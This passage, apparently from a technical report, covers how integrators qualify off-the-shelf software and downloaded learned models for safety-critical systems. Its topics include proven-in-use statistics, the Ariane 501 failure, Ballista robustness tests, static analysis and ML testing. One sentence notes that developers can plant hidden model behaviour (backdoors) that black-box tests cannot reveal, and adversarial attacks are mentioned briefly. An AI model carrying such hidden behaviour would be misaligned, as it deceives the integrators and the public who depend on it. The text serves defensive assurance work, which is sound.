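For a component that acts only on demand, the integrator counts demands instead of hours. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, require 4,600 failure-free tests for 99 per cent confidence that the component fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the computerised protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, to support a claim of that size.

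A record that contains failures is still usable. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, explains a more general formula in which the required hours grow with the number of failures. At 95 per cent confidence, a single failure raises the requirement by a little over half. Some engineers reject this method because they think a software failure reveals a fault, which the supplier should correct before starting the count again.

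### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that future use will resemble past use, that each hour of past use was an independent test of the component, that somebody noticed every failure, and that the software did not change during that period.

Bishop and Povyakalo show how much a failure estimate depends on the tests resembling real use. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which engineers have divided among five kinds of demand according to how often they expect each one. The rarest kind, at 0.2 per cent of demands, gets six tests. At 95 per cent confidence, the results support a failure probability of at most about 0.001 per demand. If the rarest kind turns out to make up 10.2 per cent of real demands, the bound rises to 0.040 for the same software and test results. It rises because six successes are compatible with a failure probability of nearly 40 per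 cent on that kind of demand, which now makes up a tenth of the total.

The remedy takes few extra tests if the engineers correctly suspect what will change. With 300 extra tests of the rare kind, the bound is only 0.0022 in the changed conditions, and with 300 extra tests of all five kinds, it stays at 0.001.

Adding up hours from many copies assumes that a thousand machines running for a thousand hours each are as informative as one machine running for a million. Analog Devices questions this assumption, with good reason. A thousand hours is about 42 days, so a counter that overflows after 49 days of continuous running would not overflow on any of the thousand machines. Together they would record a million hours without a failure, but each would fail about a week later if left running.

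Field records also miss failures and can overstate use. Users put up with glitches that go away on restart and don't report them, another part of the system may mask a fault, and some of the units a supplier counts as in service are spares in a warehouse. If only one failure in ten reaches the manufacturer, 300 million hours without a reported failure count as only 30 million in the formula.

Strictly speaking, a change to the software resets the count to zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a repair deserves suspicion, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. In their view, the only way to become confident that a repair introduced no new fault is to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure.

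### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket, on flight 501, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. Its inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's position and movement, reused software that had a good record on Ariane 4. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to that software.

One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number never grew that large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would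 go.

The programmers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to save processing time, because they judged that physical limits or a wide margin made an overflow impossible. They were right for Ariane 4, but nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory. The routine aligned the unit before launch, and Ariane 5 did not need it after lift-off. It kept running into the flight because of a requirement that applied only to Ariane 4.

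In Bishop and Povyakalo's terms, Ariane 5 produced a kind of demand that had never been tested. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have set an upper bound below 1 on the probability of failure on that kind of demand.

### The thresholds in the standards

For a function in continuous use at SIL 2, IEC 61508-7, the part of the standard that describes techniques, calls for 30 million failure-free hours at 95 per cent confidence or 46 million at 99 per cent. Analog Devices explains that these figures come from the formula above with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 2 band. The standard may use the strict end because the component is only part of a safety function and should account for only about a tenth of the failures the function is allowed. On the same basis, at 99 per cent confidence, SIL 3 needs the 460 million hours worked out earlier and SIL 4 needs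 ten times as many.

Hours of past operation are necessary but not sufficient. The integrator also has to match inputs and timing between the old and new uses, and the 2016 specification on software proven in use goes only up to SIL 2, however long the record is. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508-3 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, even though, according to IEC 61508-7, such methods can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

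Clause 14 of ISO 26262-8 uses the same formula but requires only 70 per cent confidence. The highest acceptable rate of incidents is 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL A, 10⁻⁸ at ASIL B and C, and 10⁻⁹ at ASIL D. A carmaker that has seen no incident therefore needs from 12 million hours of service at ASIL A to 1.2 billion at ASIL D, as the first column of the table shows. The million cars driven for 400 hours a year would reach the ASIL D figure in three years.

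Seventy per cent is a low level of confidence for a safety claim. A component whose true rate lies exactly at the limit has a 30 per cent chance of producing the required clean record. If the standard required 99 per cent confidence, that chance would be 1 per cent. The analysis of changes is the stricter part of the clause. In a worked example from the guidelines to the standard's first edition (ISO, 2012), the analysis of changes comes before the target values.

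### Why testing cannot stand in for long use

A new component has no field record, so its developers might hope to create one by testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long this would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The often-quoted figure of 114,155 years is for ten copies, about as many as most projects could afford.

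Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same demonstration takes about 16 months. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time.

Butler and Finelli reject two shortcuts. The first is to correct faults as they appear and use a reliability growth model to project the improvement forward. They took data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

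The other shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version failed once in a million runs and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers working separately make similar mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that the failures of highly reliable versions are independent would take as long as testing the whole system directly. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

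Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no useful belief, and then sees a program run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Such an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of another billion. In another of their examples, engineers who test a program for 1,000 hours and want an even chance of a million hours without failure must essentially start the test already believing that the program will run that long.

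A supplier's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If a company's development method has succeeded on all n of its previous products, and the observer had no earlier opinion of the method, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92 per cent, which is a reasonable basis for choosing a supplier but leaves one chance in twelve that the new product misses its target. The calculation assumes that all the products were equally difficult.

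Some engineers concluded from this work that nobody can ever demonstrate a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never set such a limit and that it would be absurd to apply one to every system. Cheap computing had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt then shifted to whether the simulator was faithful and whether the program that checked the results was correct. Littlewood and colleagues had already advised the regulator in 1998 that safety cases should not rely on software being more reliable than anyone can demonstrate.

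### A bound for software that gets repaired

The failure-free formula assumes that the software does not change, but the usual argument for a popular product is that its users find faults and its supplier removes them. Bishop and Bloomfield turned this argument into a formula in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*.

A fault that would cause failures at a rate λ has probability e^(−λt) of staying hidden, and so uncorrected, through t years of use. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is λe^(−λt). This is small if λ is large, because users will almost certainly have found the fault, and also if λ is small, because the fault rarely causes a failure. The contribution is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t). A program with N faults at release therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e·t).

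In practice a supplier may need several failure reports before it can diagnose a fault. If each fault causes d failures before its repair, the bound on the mean time to failure (MTTF) becomes:

MTTF(t) ≥ e·t / (N·d)

If a program is released with 100 faults and each is repaired at its first sign, then after a total of 10,000 years of use across all copies, it should run for at least 272 years between failures on average. That is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is within the SIL 2 band.

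Now suppose the supplier issues an update that adds functions and five new faults, and that users have run it for ten years in total. For the new faults alone, the bound is 2.718 × 10 / 5, or about 5.4 years. This allows a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. The five new faults add more to the allowed failure rate than the 100 old ones because the old ones have been through 10,000 years of use. The old bound of 272 years returns only after users have run the new version for another 2,500 years in total, which 10,000 copies running continuously would do in three months. An integrator with the choice should therefore let others use a major release first.

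The formula is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every fault has the failure rate that would most reduce reliability at the time being assessed. For realistic programs, Bishop and Bloomfield expect the true reliability to be better than the bound by a factor of less than ten. They compared the bound with data from laboratory programs, commercial systems and telephone switches. It held fairly well over long periods but sometimes failed over short ones, notably when telephone companies installed the switches at new sites, where different settings and calling patterns may have exposed faults that earlier customers had not encountered.

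The weak point of the bound is N, the number of faults in the program. Engineers can estimate N from the program's size, but nobody knows it in advance, and in several of these comparisons Bishop and Bloomfield set it at one and a half times the number of faults already found. Their bound also counts only repairs that reach the user. A carmaker that froze a library at version 2 gains nothing from the faults other users have since found unless it installs the corrections.

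Bishop later used the idea of repair to question whether safety-critical software has to be ultra-reliable. According to Adelard's summary of his 2013 paper, one can claim a higher level of safety by counting both the correction of faults in service and anything outside the software that prevents a failure from causing an accident. Suppose a product has ten faults, each of which causes one failure before it is repaired. The product can then fail only ten times in its life across all copies, and if one failure in a hundred leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.1. The argument is sound for a supplier that repairs faults quickly in every copy, but some of the evidence comes from failures that affect the public.

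### Which assumptions survive in a learned component

The failure-free formula uses no information about a component's internals, so it also applies to a trained model whose weights stay fixed. If a carmaker installs one version of a lane-marking detector in a million cars that have the same camera and drive on the same kinds of road, the carmaker could in principle read the required hours from the table.

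The first difficulty would be counting the failures. People notice when a program crashes, but a detector that misses a cyclist for two seconds still produces ordinary-looking output, and unless the cyclist is hit, nobody may ever know. To count such errors, the carmaker would have to store images and have people or a better model check them. Most of a fleet's driving is not checked this way, and hours in which nobody could have noticed a failure add no evidence to the record.

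The inputs to a learned component also change over time. A camera lens ages, a city repaints its cycle lanes, and electric scooters appear that were absent from the training images. Conventional software can also fail when conditions change, as it did on Ariane 501, but its engineers can often name the quantity that matters and look up the largest value the code will accept. Bishop and Povyakalo's correction for a changed mix of demands requires a list of the kinds of demand and a count of past tests for each. An engineer can list weather, lighting and road type for an image classifier, but because nobody chose the features the model uses, the list may omit the distinction on which its errors depend.

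Retraining weakens a record of past use more than an ordinary update does. The calculation with five new faults assumes that the supplier changed nothing else in the program, so the faults removed earlier stayed removed. Further training does not guarantee this, because a model can lose old abilities as it gains new ones. The cautious course is to treat a retrained model as new software with no hours of use. A company that retrains its driving model every two months therefore never builds up a long record for any version, however many miles its cars cover.

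A deeper problem with the Bishop-Bloomfield bound is that the number of faults, N, has no clear meaning in a learned component. A conventional fault is a mistake at a particular place in the code, and fixing it prevents every failure it caused. A pedestrian detector's errors may be spread over many small groups of images, with no common cause that an engineer could remove. Bishop and Bloomfield considered a similar extreme case, a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults. Testing and correction would not change its failure rate, and the bound would not apply. Real models fall between that case and ordinary software, since retraining on the right images does eliminate some whole classes of error. But until someone can justify a value for N, an integrator should not use the formula for a model.

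### Prior belief and the mileage of driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, contains the best-known calculation for automated vehicles. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the failure-free formula, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher.

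That calculation ignores everything the developers learned before the cars went on the road. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge, but the answer then depends on a starting belief that engineers may be tempted to make too favourable. One response is to assume the least favourable belief that fits the little the engineers can defend. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues argue for treating confidence in such claims formally. Suppose, for example, that an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a system fails on at most one demand in a thousand. The remaining 1 per cent could cover a system that always fails, so the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as 1.1 per cent, eleven times the figure in the claim.

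Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues brought this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, to road testing in 2019. Suppose that the developers can justify a belief, with probability θ, that the rate of fatal failures is at most ε per mile, and they want to know whether it is below a target p. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly ε if they are right and only just above p if they are wrong. After n miles without a fatal failure, their confidence in meeting the target is at least:

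θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Suppose the target is Kalra and Paddock's human rate and ε is a tenth of it. If the developers start out 90 per cent sure, the formula gives 95 per cent confidence after about 76 million miles. If they start out 50 per cent sure, they need about 300 million miles, slightly more than in the calculation without a prior belief. At 10 per cent, they need over 520 million. Conservative inference therefore reduces the required mileage only when the evidence from before the road tests is strong, which seems right.

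Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. Even if the software had caused no deaths in that distance, the failure-free formula would support only a rate below about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human figure. With the 90 per cent starting belief, the same distance would be more than enough. The conclusion therefore depends on whether Waymo can justify that belief from its design, simulation and testing. The company also changed its software repeatedly over those miles. The mileage is far more informative about common events, such as crashes that cause injuries, than about deaths.

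The integrator of a downloaded model is in a weaker position because, without training records, it has little basis for a 90 per cent belief and so needs the larger mileages. It cannot use Waymo's mileage, which is evidence about one company's complete vehicles, with their lidar, maps and remote staff, not about a camera model in another company's car.

The mileage also falls short of what ISO 26262 requires. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 127 million miles is about 5 million hours, less than half of the clause 14 requirement for ASIL A. Ordinary cars with driver assistance accumulate hours much faster, and a million of them exceed the ASIL B figure within four months. But a driver is also watching the road in those cars. When the detector misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes, the failure goes unrecorded unless the carmaker records every time the driver braked and the detector had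 seen nothing.

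## Testing and analysing a component without its development records

An integrator without development records or a long service history can still examine the component itself. Many integrators have to start with black-box evidence, which comes from the component's inputs and outputs, because white-box evidence usually requires source code that the supplier keeps private.

### Evidence from outside the component

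The integrator first needs requirements to test against, such as those IEC 62304 makes a manufacturer write for SOUP. *Contract Based Justification for COTS Component* proposes that the integrator record these requirements and the level of assurance it needs as a "contract". Tests can then show whether the component meets the contract under the conditions tried.

Tests of normal operation are not enough, because a bug elsewhere or a failing sensor may send the component values that its designers never expected. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) reports that in some mature test suites, tests of invalid conditions outnumber tests of valid ones by four or five to one. Engineers can also inject faults, for instance by corrupting memory or disconnecting a sensor, and observe how the system responds. This can show whether an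 alarm or a backup works before anyone depends on it.

### When the integrator needs to look inside

Black-box tests give little support for a claim that something never happens. If a diagnostic function shares a processor with a braking function, the integrator may need to show that the diagnostic function never overwrites the braking function's memory. A million tests without an overwrite do not rule one out, but static analysis of every instruction that writes to memory might. White-box evidence is also necessary when the required failure rate is lower than tests can demonstrate, or when a failure depends on two events happening within a fraction of a microsecond of each other.

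Structural coverage shows which parts of the code the tests missed, but it cannot reveal code that the developers forgot to write. For example, a test suite could exercise every line of a program that never checks for division by zero. *Mutation Testing* (2016) explains that robustness tests often find such omissions. Reconstructed design documents help engineers trace how one part of a program affects another, if someone checks the documents against the code.

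Black-box and white-box evidence combined can be stronger than either alone. Adelard used both on a smart sensor, in which software converts a raw signal into a measurement. Engineers first analysed the code to prove that the calculation was monotonic, so that, for example, a higher signal never produced a lower measurement. The result for any signal between two tested signals therefore had to lie between their results. This meant that a limited set of tests could guarantee a maximum error over the whole range, which tests alone could not do.

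### The Ballista tests of operating systems

Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek of Carnegie Mellon University developed Ballista, a program that automatically tests software with invalid inputs. They tried it on POSIX, a standard set of operating system functions that programs call to open files, reserve memory and so on.

Automatic testing normally needs a precise description of correct behaviour, which off-the-shelf software often lacks. Ballista can work without one because it checks only whether a function crashes or hangs. It needs a list of each function's inputs and their types, but not the source code.

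For each data type, the researchers chose a few awkward values and some ordinary ones. The integers included 0, −1 and the largest number the computer could store. The memory addresses included a null address and one the program had already freed. Ballista then called each function with every combination of values, except for seven functions that had more than 5,000 combinations, for which it ran a sample of 5,000. The function that reads from a file takes a file, a memory area and a length. These had 13, 15 and 16 values respectively, which multiply to 3,120 tests. Because the functions shared data types, 190 values across 20 types were enough to test 233 functions, which took about three hours.

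The tests had to include ordinary values. On several systems, a request to write zero bytes succeeded whatever the other inputs were, so the crash appeared only when a normal length was combined with an empty address.

The table gives the results for all ten operating systems. The failure rate is the percentage of tests in which the test program crashed or hung, averaged over the functions.

| System | Functions tested | Functions with no failure | Average failure rate | One function crashed the whole system |
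|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIX 4.1 | 186 | 58% | 9.99% | No |
| LynxOS 2.4.0 | 223 | 51% | 11.89% | Yes |
| Linux 2.0.18 | 190 | 55% | 12.54% | No |
| Irix 6.2 | 226 | 58% | 12.62% | Yes |
| HP-UX B.10.20 | 186 | 49% | 13.05% | Yes |
| SunOS 5.5 | 233 | 55% | 14.55% | No |
| Digital Unix 4.0 | 233 | 47% | 15.07% | No |
| NetBSD 1.3 | 182 | 46% | 16.39% | No |
| FreeBSD 2.2.5 | 175 | 44% | 20.28% | No |
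| QNX 4.24 | 206 | 37% | 22.69% | No |

These rates do not predict how often the systems would fail in service, since normal programs rarely supply such inputs. They also do not measure the number of bugs, because one missing check can cause hundreds of failed tests. A system with a low average rate can still fail severely. LynxOS had the second-lowest rate, but a single call could crash the entire computer. An integrator choosing between systems would need to know which functions failed, how badly, and whether its own application calls them.

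The 1998 version could not detect a function that accepted a bad input and continued without reporting an error. *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems* (Koopman and DeVale, 2000) extended the work to 15 systems and looked for these silent failures. Between 18 and 33 per cent of the exceptional tests ended a function abnormally, and about 6 to 19 per cent produced no sign of an error. Individual calls crashed five systems completely. A silent failure can be more dangerous than a crash, because a watchdog timer can restart a program that has stopped but will not detect one that is running on false data.

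In *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*, Shelton, Koopman and Devale (2000) ran more than two million tests on six versions of Windows and reported similar vulnerabilities in Windows 95, 98 and CE.

All these versions are obsolete, so their scores are no guide to current products. One finding still matters, which is that after years of commercial use, about half the functions still could not handle some invalid inputs, probably because ordinary programs seldom sent them. In a new safety system, a faulty neighbouring component might send such inputs on the first day.

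### Adelard's analysis of an industrial controller

In *Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2003) examined the software of a widely used, general-purpose industrial control system that a customer wanted to use in a new safety application. Plants had used the system for more than ten years, and its software had run for at least three million hours. The supplier's code contained about 100,000 lines of C and 20,000 lines of assembler, a language close to the processor's own instructions.

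*Software criticality analysis of COTS/SOUP* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2003) describes how a team first ranked the parts of the software by their importance to safety. In this step, the team also had to show that the less important parts were separate from the critical ones. When it reverse engineered the code, it found that the architecture and design documents alone would have been misleading.

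The team looked for things that are wrong in any program, "whatever it is meant to do", such as variables used before they had been given a value, calculations that could write outside their own data, and tasks that claimed a shared resource and never released it. They did not attempt a complete proof that the code met its specification, like the one attempted for the Sizewell B protection system, because it would have taken too long and there was no formal specification to prove the code against.

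Several commercial tools scanned the C code, and the team wrote small scripts to pick out suspicious lines of assembler. Analysts then judged each finding, passed the doubtful ones to experts on the product, and reviewed the experts' reasons. For every 1,000 lines of code, the tools produced about 100 findings. The analysts reported about ten of these to the experts, who accepted about one as a genuine problem. The work took about three person-days per 1,000 lines.

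Seventy per cent of the accepted findings were minor departures from good practice. Another 13 per cent were harmless in the current version but might become faults if someone changed the code. The remaining 17 per cent were minor safety problems that needed correction.

The assessment combined static analysis with stress tests, document reviews and a study of field experience. Static analysis produced 55.6 per cent of the findings but none of the major or critical safety faults. Field experience had revealed most of those, and the supplier had already corrected them. They tended to involve timing, communication between devices, or software not adapted to new hardware, and analysis of the code's structure rarely detects such faults. The comparison somewhat understates what static analysis can find, because the corrected faults were no longer in the code.

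One of the tools could not process most of the C code, and every tool missed some problems of the kind it was designed to find. A clean report from a single tool would therefore have been weak evidence.

Tools have improved, but people still have to sort through the findings. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) describes Adelard's work on the input and output modules of another mature, widely used industrial system. A commercial tool reported 2,462 possible defects. Analysts reduced these to 95 significant findings, then to 13 separate issues, and then to eight that needed action. Six of the eight were race conditions, in which the result depends on the order of two events.

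In one example, a timer copied a 32-bit clock in two halves. If the clock ticked over between copies, the program could combine the old lower half with the new upper half and record a start time about 65 seconds in the future. The vulnerable interval lasted 100 nanoseconds. With one reading a second, the error would occur about once every 20.8 years on one device, but about every four months in a plant with 60 devices.

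A tester would be unlikely to find that fault, and an operator who saw it once would probably blame something else. These studies suggest that wide use removes the faults that ordinary operation triggers, but leaves those that need unusual inputs or rare timing. When a component has a good service record, its integrator should therefore focus on robustness tests and static analysis, which target the faults that the record is least likely to reveal.

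### How many techniques survive for a learned component

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, made an early attempt to count how many established techniques would work for machine learning. They examined the 75 software techniques in the standard's first edition, 34 of which apply to individual units. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only within such units and connect them with conventional code.

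Salay and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the standard's unit-level techniques did not apply to learned components. For example, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no meaning for a set of weights. Techniques such as testing at the boundaries of the input range needed no change, because they do not depend on how the component works inside. Others needed adapting, including the walk-through, in which reviewers follow the program's logic step by step. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard state the purpose of each technique, so that engineers could find another way to achieve it.

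A simple count gives a minor coding rule the same weight as a major test. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) expanded the list to 83 methods and gave more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. They also distinguished two obstacles, the lack of a specification and the inability to interpret the model. "Verification" in their table means checking a design against its specification, for example by inspection or proof.

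| Condition | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

An integrator that can write a good specification can therefore still use nearly all the tests, even if the model is opaque. A downloaded pedestrian detector usually has neither a full specification nor an interpretable structure. Only methods that need neither can work for it, so at most 26 per cent of verification methods and 52 per cent of testing methods remain usable.

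These figures are partly out of date, since later documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 give engineers methods made for AI. But research was slow to produce such methods. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that no certification method for such systems yet existed. In 2025 the National Academies found that verifying learned components still has to rely on testing, because formal proofs cover only narrow properties and do not scale to large networks.

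The next table sets out the nearest substitute for each conventional technique.

| Conventional technique | Nearest substitute for a learned component | What the substitute leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against written requirements | Error rates on labelled data that match the operational profile | Which inputs will fail |
| Invalid inputs | Damaged, altered or irrelevant inputs | Changes that nobody thought to try |
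| Injected faults | Altered weights or broken connections | Mistakes learned from the data |
| Structural coverage | Coverage of listed conditions in the test data | Conditions missing from the list |
| Static analysis | Proofs of narrow properties, mostly for small networks | Most behaviour of large networks |
| Design review | Interpretability methods | Whether the explanation is complete |

### Testing against an operational profile

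A perception model will almost always fail some tests, so the integrator usually estimates an error rate instead of counting failure-free hours. The estimate depends on the mix of inputs.

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in daylight, 4 per cent on dry nights and 20 per cent on rainy nights. If those conditions account for 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the pedestrians a car meets, the detector will miss 2.4 per cent overall. The same detector would miss 1.3 per cent on a test set with proportions of 95, 4 and 1 per cent, and 4.9 per cent in a darker, wetter country with proportions of 50, 35 and 15 per cent. The integrator should keep separate results for each condition so that it can recalculate the overall miss rate for a new market.

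An integrator needs far more test images of rare conditions than a representative sample of traffic would contain. If the integrator has images of only 100 pedestrians on rainy nights and the detector misses 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 13 to 29 per cent. A hundred consecutive video frames of one pedestrian would be worth little more than a single test, because the detector will tend to get them all right or all wrong.

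The reference annotations used to score a detector can also be wrong. The National Academies list missing boxes, badly placed boxes and incorrect labels among the mistakes people make when annotating images. If the annotator and the detector both overlook the same child, the test records no error. To demonstrate a very low error rate, a second person has to label at least a sample of the images independently.

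The mix of inputs often changes more than developers expect. According to the National Academies, medical imaging systems trained on data from a university hospital frequently perform worse in a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans. An integrator that tests only on the model developer's data would miss this drop in performance.

Some tasks have no agreed correct answer. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that evaluators of such tasks often compare the model with the people or system it would replace, which may never have been certified. Showing that a model is no worse than current practice can be useful, but it does not show that either is safe enough.

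### Testing robustness

Ballista's rule that a function must not crash or hang is nearly useless for testing a neural network, which will return a confident-looking answer even for a photograph of a sofa or a screen of random dots. In Ballista's terms, almost all of the network's failures are silent. The tester needs a different rule, such as that the answer should stay the same when the input changes in a way that does not matter. If a detector finds a cyclist in a photograph, it should still find the cyclist after the tester darkens the image slightly or adds a few raindrops. This test needs no new labels, because the original answer serves as the reference.

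Testers can also search for the change that does the most damage. An adversarial attack alters an image, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies it. RobustBench, a public benchmark, measures how often image classifiers remain correct under such attacks. The National Academies' 2025 report put the best accuracy at not much more than 70 per cent. Ordinary rain does not target a model's weaknesses as an attack does, so this figure does not predict failures on the road. But it does show that a small change can defeat a model that performs well on the original images, and other researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers.

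For some attacks, formal methods can prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the component's output. The National Academies regard these methods as highly restrictive. A proof might cover every image whose pixel values differ from the original's by less than a small total amount, but a shadow across a road sign changes them by far more.

Salay and colleagues mention injecting faults into a neural network by breaking its connections or changing its weights at random. This could show a carmaker whether a memory error might make a detector fail without warning, but not whether the detector learned the right pattern.

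The conventional code around a model still needs conventional robustness tests. A program that prepares camera images might crash on an empty frame or send the model an old one. Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, tested 17 robots, autonomous systems and robotics libraries over five years and found hundreds of bugs. An integrator can run such tests on the code around a downloaded model without any training records.

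Robustness testing cannot rule out sabotage. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can plant behaviour in a model that no feasible set of black-box tests will reveal.

### Coverage of the test data

Because structural coverage means little for a model, engineers instead measure how well the test data cover the conditions of use. They list properties such as weather, lighting, road type and pedestrians' clothing, and count the test images for each value.

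The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, since ten properties with four values each have 4¹⁰, or just over a million. A practical compromise is to cover every pair of values, such as snow with a dark coat. There are only 720 such pairs, and each image covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images could include every pair at least once. That would be enough to reveal a missing combination, but measuring an error rate might take hundreds of images for each important pair.

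A coverage table is most useful for finding gaps. If it shows no wheelchair users at night, the integrator knows what to photograph next. A full table is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because it covers only the attributes someone thought to record. For the system that distinguished bears from dogs, a table that left out the background could have looked complete even though nearly every bear stood in snow.

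Researchers have also proposed counting how many of a neural network's neurons the tests activate. This resembles structural coverage more closely, but a neuron can be active when the network's answer is wrong, and a high count does not show that the tests included the dangerous cases.

For part of the problem, the integrator can write rules that apply to every input. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. A tester can check millions of unlabelled images for detections that break this rule. This check catches some false alarms but no missed pedestrians, so the labelled tests are still needed.

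### Why reading the weights is not like reading the code

Bishop and colleagues could analyse a controller without a specification because certain instructions are wrong in any program. A learned component's weights have no equivalent errors, since no single value is a mistake in itself. Static analysis can check the program that multiplies the weights, but that program can run correctly even if the weights make the component fail to detect every pedestrian.

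Programmers also divide code into parts with separate purposes so that other people can understand and change it, but training does not have that aim. Salay and colleagues point out that even if an analyst found parts of a network with distinct functions, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange them arbitrarily. A reviewer may therefore learn little about the next version from an analysis of the current one.

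Interpretability research tries to produce usable explanations of learned models. Some methods describe a whole model, while others explain a single output, for instance by marking the parts of an image that influenced it most. Salay and Czarnecki note that a reviewer who could follow a pedestrian classifier's logic would not need a written specification to spot errors in it, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. If an explanation marks the pavement instead of the person, the integrator has reason to run more tests or reject the model.

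Such methods are good for finding particular faults, but they do not yet show that no others exist. The marked pavement explains one answer, and that explanation is an approximation that may omit something important. Lee and colleagues write that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks cannot be interpreted in causal terms, so a safety argument cannot depend fully on understanding the parts. They still include mechanistic evidence, drawn from a model's internals, among the kinds a safety case may use. For now, it is reasonable to use such evidence to supplement tests.

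Small models are an exception, because engineers can design a network with a few numerical inputs to be monotonic, and Adelard's combination of proof and testing could then bound its error. This might suit a model that estimates the temperature of a motor. It would not help with a model that processes camera images, because an image has millions of inputs and there is no reason for the output to always rise as any one of them rises.

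### Benchmark scores as evidence

The publisher of a downloaded model often supplies scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or images. The scores are easy to obtain and compare, so an integrator may be tempted to use them in place of its own tests.

The first problem is that the test data may overlap with the training data. If a fifth of a benchmark's images were in the training data, and the model got 99 per cent of those right but only 80 per cent of the others, its published score would be 83.8 per cent, although 80 per cent is the better guide to new images. Without the training records, the integrator does not know what fraction overlaps and so cannot correct the score.

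Even a clean benchmark measures a different task from the one the component will perform. A score for naming the main object in a photograph does not show how well the model finds a half-hidden child from a moving car. Most benchmarks also count all mistakes equally, although failing to brake for a person is much more dangerous than braking for a plastic bag. Salay and Czarnecki warn that even representative data may contain few safety-critical cases, because those are often rare. A model can therefore fail on most of them and still score well on average.

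Public scores are still useful for choosing which models to test. Ballista's results likewise let a buyer compare operating systems, but did not predict how any of them would perform in a particular product. For qualification, the integrator needs test data from its own cameras and intended roads, with labels that match its requirements. If it records the images after the model's publication date and keeps them private, they cannot have been in the training data. It will need new images when the publisher releases another version, unless it is sure the old ones never left its control.

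## Limiting the harm a component can do

Tests and analysis always leave some chance that a component will fail, and for a downloaded model that chance is usually far higher than a safety function allows. The rest of the system then has to keep a failure from hurting anyone. Bishop and colleagues list the main defences for SOUP: partitions, wrappers, checks on results, diverse components, external interlocks and watchdogs. Each stops only some failures.

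### Partitioning

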